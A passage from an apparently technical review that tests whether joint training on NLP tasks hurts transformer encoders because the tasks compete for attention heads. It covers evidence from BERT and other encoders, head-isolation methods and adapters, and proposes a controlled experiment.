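In BERT, all five tasks score lower when trained together than when trained separately, though NER's drop is smaller than the spread between runs. He and Choi also trained BERT on each of the ten pairs of tasks, and no pair improved both tasks. SRL scores lower when paired with DEP (82.05) than in the five-task model, and NER scores lower when paired with CON (88.38). These are exceptions to He and Choi's claim that the five-task model does worst of all the combinations.

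The appendix's own table contradicts its claim that single-task models also win on every task in the other three encoders. NER improves in all three joint models and SRL in two of them, although SRL's gain in RoBERTa is too small to count. In ELECTRA, pairing POS with either NER or SRL slightly improves both tasks in the pair. Only the losses for DEP and CON are consistent across encoders and clearly larger than the variation between runs.

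### Do tasks with similar maps lose more?

If competition for heads causes the losses, tasks with more similar maps should lower each other's scores more. DEP and SRL fit this prediction in BERT. They have the most similar maps (a correlation of 0.91) and the largest combined loss of any pair (0.88 points for SRL and 0.12 for DEP). But across all ten pairs, the rank correlation between map similarity and the combined change in score is only −0.39, which could easily be chance with so few pairs. Without the DEP and SRL pair, it is −0.16.

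The other encoders are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Pairing SRL with DEP *raises* its score by 0.61 points in RoBERTa, 0.74 in ELECTRA and 0.72 in DeBERTa, while DEP loses about 0.1. The partner that lowers SRL's score in all four encoders is NER, by 0.20 to 0.54 points, and in BERT the maps for NER and SRL are among the least similar. (He and Choi give map correlations only for BERT, so DEP and SRL may share fewer heads in the others.)

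With about half its heads pruned, the joint BERT beats the full joint model on four of the five tasks. SRL rises from 82.30 to 82.77, which recovers three quarters of its drop from joint training. Pruning didn't give SRL any heads of its own, so a lack of private heads can't be the main reason for that drop. The penalty on open gates may have acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise in its training data.

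### Other causes of the same loss

A joint model differs from a single-task model in several ways besides the sharing of heads. One is loss balancing. He and Choi rescale the loss of task $t$ using running averages $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ of each task's last five losses:

$$\mathcal{L}'_t=\frac{\sum_i\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i}{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_t}\,\mathcal{L}_t$$

This gives all five losses about the same size, but it also increases a task's multiplier as the task gets closer to being solved. If the tagger's recent losses average 0.02 and the role labeller's 0.5, the same raw loss counts 25 times as much for tagging. The joint encoder may keep adjusting to a task on which it has little left to learn, at the expense of harder ones.

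Sampling matters less here than on GLUE, because the datasets are similar in size and each task supplies 17% to 21% of the batches. On GLUE, proportional sampling draws MNLI batches 46 times as often as CoLA batches. Li and colleagues compared it with an annealed schedule that lowers this ratio each epoch, to about two by the end. For a joint BERT-base, changing only the schedule raised the average test score from 78.3 to 79.8 and the CoLA score from 41.8 to 49.8. A single-task BERT scores 52.1 on CoLA, so proportional sampling accounted for most of the negative transfer on that task.

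The output layers also differ. POS has a single linear layer, CON has a two-stage parser, and SRL ranks spans of words. All of them take the same final vector for each word as input, so tasks could interfere by needing different information in that vector, even if no two tasks depended on the same heads. They could also interfere in the feed-forward layers, which all the tasks update during training.

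Ordinary training settings may account for some of the rest. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat complicated multi-task training methods. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisation. A method for reducing conflict can therefore improve a joint model even if conflict wasn't the problem.

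Conflicts are more common in some settings than in others. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that they arise naturally and vary with the layer and the learning rate, but hardly depend on the model's capacity. This is some evidence against the idea that tasks conflict because they have too few heads. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in small language models but rare in large-scale training, where the tasks' gradients are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular.

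### Letting each task train its own heads

Training methods that assign heads to tasks can be used to test the maps. If tasks interfere because they share heads, separating the heads should help, and following a map that identifies the right heads should help more than assigning heads at random.

Li and colleagues tried this with Important Attention-head Training. They train a joint model normally for most of the run, then rank the heads for each task by gradient score. For the last 5% to 15% of training, a batch from task $i$ updates only that task's top heads:

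$$\theta_h\leftarrow\theta_h-\eta\,M_{i,h}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $M_{i,h}$ is 1 if head $h$ is on the task's list and 0 otherwise. Every head still runs, and the weights outside attention train as before.

The method raised the average GLUE test score by 0.76 points across five models. About half of that came from CoLA, which gained 3.6 points on average. The method also raised the average dissociation score in all five models. The table shows two comparisons for BERT-base, one on the GLUE development data and one on the new task of judging IMDB film reviews after four training examples.

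| Heads each task updates late in training | GLUE average | IMDB, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.64 | 72.2 |
| A random 30% | 82.71 | 77.8 |
| Its top 30% | 83.41 | 80.5 |

On GLUE, random heads give only 0.07 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the gain comes from the ranking. On IMDB, random heads give 5.6 of the 8.3 points, or about two thirds. Most of the benefit for transfer therefore comes from restricting the updates, whichever heads each task gets. The full method's advantage over normal training shrinks quickly, to 1.2 points with 32 examples.

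The GLUE result is weaker evidence that tasks compete for heads than it looks. In Li and colleagues' five-task BERT, the lists of heads most important to each task overlapped far more than random lists would. If each task got its own random draw, random selection separated the tasks more than selection by importance did, yet it improved results far less. But random selection also stopped tasks from improving many of the heads they depend on, which may have cancelled any benefit of separation. A fairer control would give each task important heads but vary how many the tasks share.

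### Sharing pruned subnetworks

In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) separated tasks more completely. For each GLUE task, they pruned heads and feed-forward blocks from BERT and retrained the rest from its pre-trained weights, much as Prasanna and colleagues had. They tried eight levels of pruning and kept the subnetwork that scored best on held-out data, calling it the task's super tickets.

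In joint training, each task then uses and updates only its own subnetwork. Each head is trained only by the one or more tasks that selected it, and heads that no task selected are removed. Compared with ordinary joint training, this method raised the average score from 82.4 to 83.3 for BERT-base and from 84.4 to 85.4 for BERT-large.

The same pruning raised the average for single-task models from 82.8 to 83.7 and from 84.1 to 85.1. The gains are the same, 0.9 and 1.0 points, even though a single-task model has no other task to interfere with it. Liang and colleagues attribute both to lower variance, meaning that a smaller model depends less on which examples happen to be in a small training set. Consistent with this, single-task models gained 3.3 points on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, but at most 0.4 on QQP, which has 364,000.

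Ticket sharing had opposite effects on two tasks that joint training had hurt in BERT-base. MRPC accuracy had fallen from 86.2% to 80.6%, and ticket sharing raised it to 87.0%, as one would expect if separating the tasks relieved interference. CoLA had fallen from 57.8 to 54.0, and ticket sharing lowered it further, to 52.0, although in BERT-large CoLA recovered most of its loss. The BERT-base subnetworks also kept 87% of the weights on average, so most tasks still trained most of the same weights.

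Li and colleagues' method got a slightly higher test average than ticket sharing for BERT-base, 80.6 against 80.1. They suggest that ranking heads before joint training works less well because the pre-trained heads are not yet specialised. That is plausible given their small dissociation scores with a frozen encoder. But the methods also differ in whether they remove parts and whether they restrict the feed-forward blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when heads are ranked.

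### Learning which heads each language uses

Gong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Better Attention to Attention*, let translation and speech recognition models learn during training which heads each language uses. Each layer has eight candidate heads, and trainable gates similar to those used for pruning select four for each language. The gates can select any four heads under the "subset" strategy, while under the "group" strategy they select one from each of four pairs.

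A speech recognition model for eight languages got 49.0% of words wrong when every language used the same four heads. The subset strategy lowered the error rate to 44.7%, and the group strategy lowered it to 40.0%. For translation from English into 14 languages, either strategy raised the BLEU score from 20.1 to about 21.

These gains are large, but they have other possible causes. The new models have twice as many heads per layer as the baseline, although each language uses only as many as the baseline has. The main comparisons include neither a random assignment of four heads nor a model in which all languages share all eight.

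The group strategy gains 4.7 points over the subset strategy, even though the subset strategy allows all the same choices and more, with 70 possible sets of heads per layer against 16. Gong and colleagues suggest that the group strategy does better because it keeps each head in a fixed position when the layer concatenates the heads' outputs. Under the subset strategy, a head can occupy different positions for different languages, so its output can be multiplied by different slices of the output matrix. Fixing the position may therefore account for a slightly larger gain than the 4.3 points from moving from shared heads to the subset strategy.

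Sharing fewer heads didn't always reduce errors, either. With 12 or 16 candidate heads, the languages shared fewer heads than with eight, but the group strategy made slightly more errors. Gong and colleagues attribute this to lost positive transfer. Arabic and Russian, which had little data, tended to share more heads with Italian, which had plenty.

*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) gives more direct evidence that particular heads can harm a model's performance in a language. Held and Yang scored each head by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the head adds across many combinations of other heads. Removing the heads scored as harmful from a fixed multilingual model improved results for a target language by up to 24.7%. However, a head can be harmful even when languages aren't competing. In Michel and colleagues' translation model, removing any one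 of four heads improved the score.

Recent work on large language models still finds both shared and specialised heads. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masks heads one after another and distinguishes heads for English, heads for Hindi and heads that serve both. *Focusing on Language* (2025) improves question answering by training only 14 to 20 multipliers on the top 2% of heads for a language. These deliberately include heads that serve many languages, so the improvement doesn't depend on using separate heads for each language.

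### Separate adapters or one larger one

Most recent attempts to separate tasks use adapters instead of heads. The common type, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $AB$ of two thin trainable matrices, giving $W+AB$. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets the adapter's size. A model can have one adapter for all tasks, or several that specialise.

Giving tasks their own adapters usually also increases the total number of trainable weights. Liu, Chang and Wu (2025) controlled for this in *From Isolation to Alignment*. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one small shared adapter scored 37.05, and R-LoRA, a method with several specialised parts, scored 42.24. A single adapter with as many weights as R-LoRA scored 42.21, so almost all of the apparent benefit of specialisation came from the extra weights.

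They then added a penalty that pushes the tasks' representations inside a shared adapter closer together. On eight reasoning tasks, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 76.48 to 80.06, the best result of any method they tested. If the main problem were that the tasks were too entangled, pushing their representations closer together should have lowered the score.

In computer vision, separate adapters did keep some advantage. *Generative Models are Generalist Multi-Task Dense Predictors* (2026) compares one adapter per task with a single shared one. Separate adapters improved the labelling of objects in images by 2.75 points when each was as large as the shared adapter, and by 1.45 points when their combined size matched it. Results on two other tasks were also slightly better with separate adapters, but depth estimation was slightly worse.

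In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 15 tasks still activated many of the same parts under methods meant to isolate them. Their method divides adapters by underlying ability rather than by task and keeps the adapters' gradients close to perpendicular. It beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 2.68 points on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference answers. They infer interference partly from this overlap in activated parts. He and Choi make the same inference, and it needs the same separate test here.

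### Isolating competition for heads

A decisive experiment would vary only the sharing of heads. DEP and SRL are the best pair to start with, since joint training lowers SRL's score by 0.88 points in BERT and the scores vary by less than 0.1 between runs. A researcher would first switch off heads in the joint model to find, say, 20 that both tasks depend on, then train the versions in the table below with the same batches, loss weights and output layers.

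| Version | What changes | Expected result if competition for heads causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint model | Nothing | SRL loses about 0.9 points |
| Private common heads | Each task gets its own copy of the 20 heads | Most of the loss disappears |
| Private minor heads | Each task gets its own copy of 20 heads that neither depends on | The loss remains |
| Private feed-forward units | Each task gets its own copy of 2,560 hidden units | The loss remains |
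| Random copies | The 20 common heads have two copies, and each batch trains one at random | The loss remains |

The feed-forward version adds the same number of weights as the private heads do, because one BERT-base head has as many weights as 128 hidden feed-forward units. The random version tests whether having two copies helps even when they don't separate the tasks. Private heads make the two tasks' vectors diverge in later layers, so the encoder has to run once for each task.

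A second approach is to vary the number of heads. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) does this with small attention models that learn several regression tasks. With at least two heads per task, the heads divide into groups that each solve one task. With fewer, a single head can serve two tasks in opposite ways. If BERT has too few heads for its tasks, adding heads should reduce the loss more than adding an equal number of weights to the feed-forward layers.

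The researcher should also measure $g_A\cdot g_B$ separately for each head during training, and compare it with the same product for two batches from one task to see how much of the conflict is noise. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) supports using gradients this way. In a model that both interprets and generates images, the changes in loss predicted from gradients had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed changes. Because a head's gradient sums contributions from every token, conflicts on some tokens can cancel agreement on others. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) therefore recommends measuring conflict token by token.

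In He and Choi's results, training with DEP harms SRL in BERT but helps it in RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Repeating these experiments on the other three encoders would test whether competition for heads explains the difference. If it does, the gradients should conflict on the common heads in BERT and mostly agree in the others. If they conflict equally in all four, that conflict can't explain the difference.
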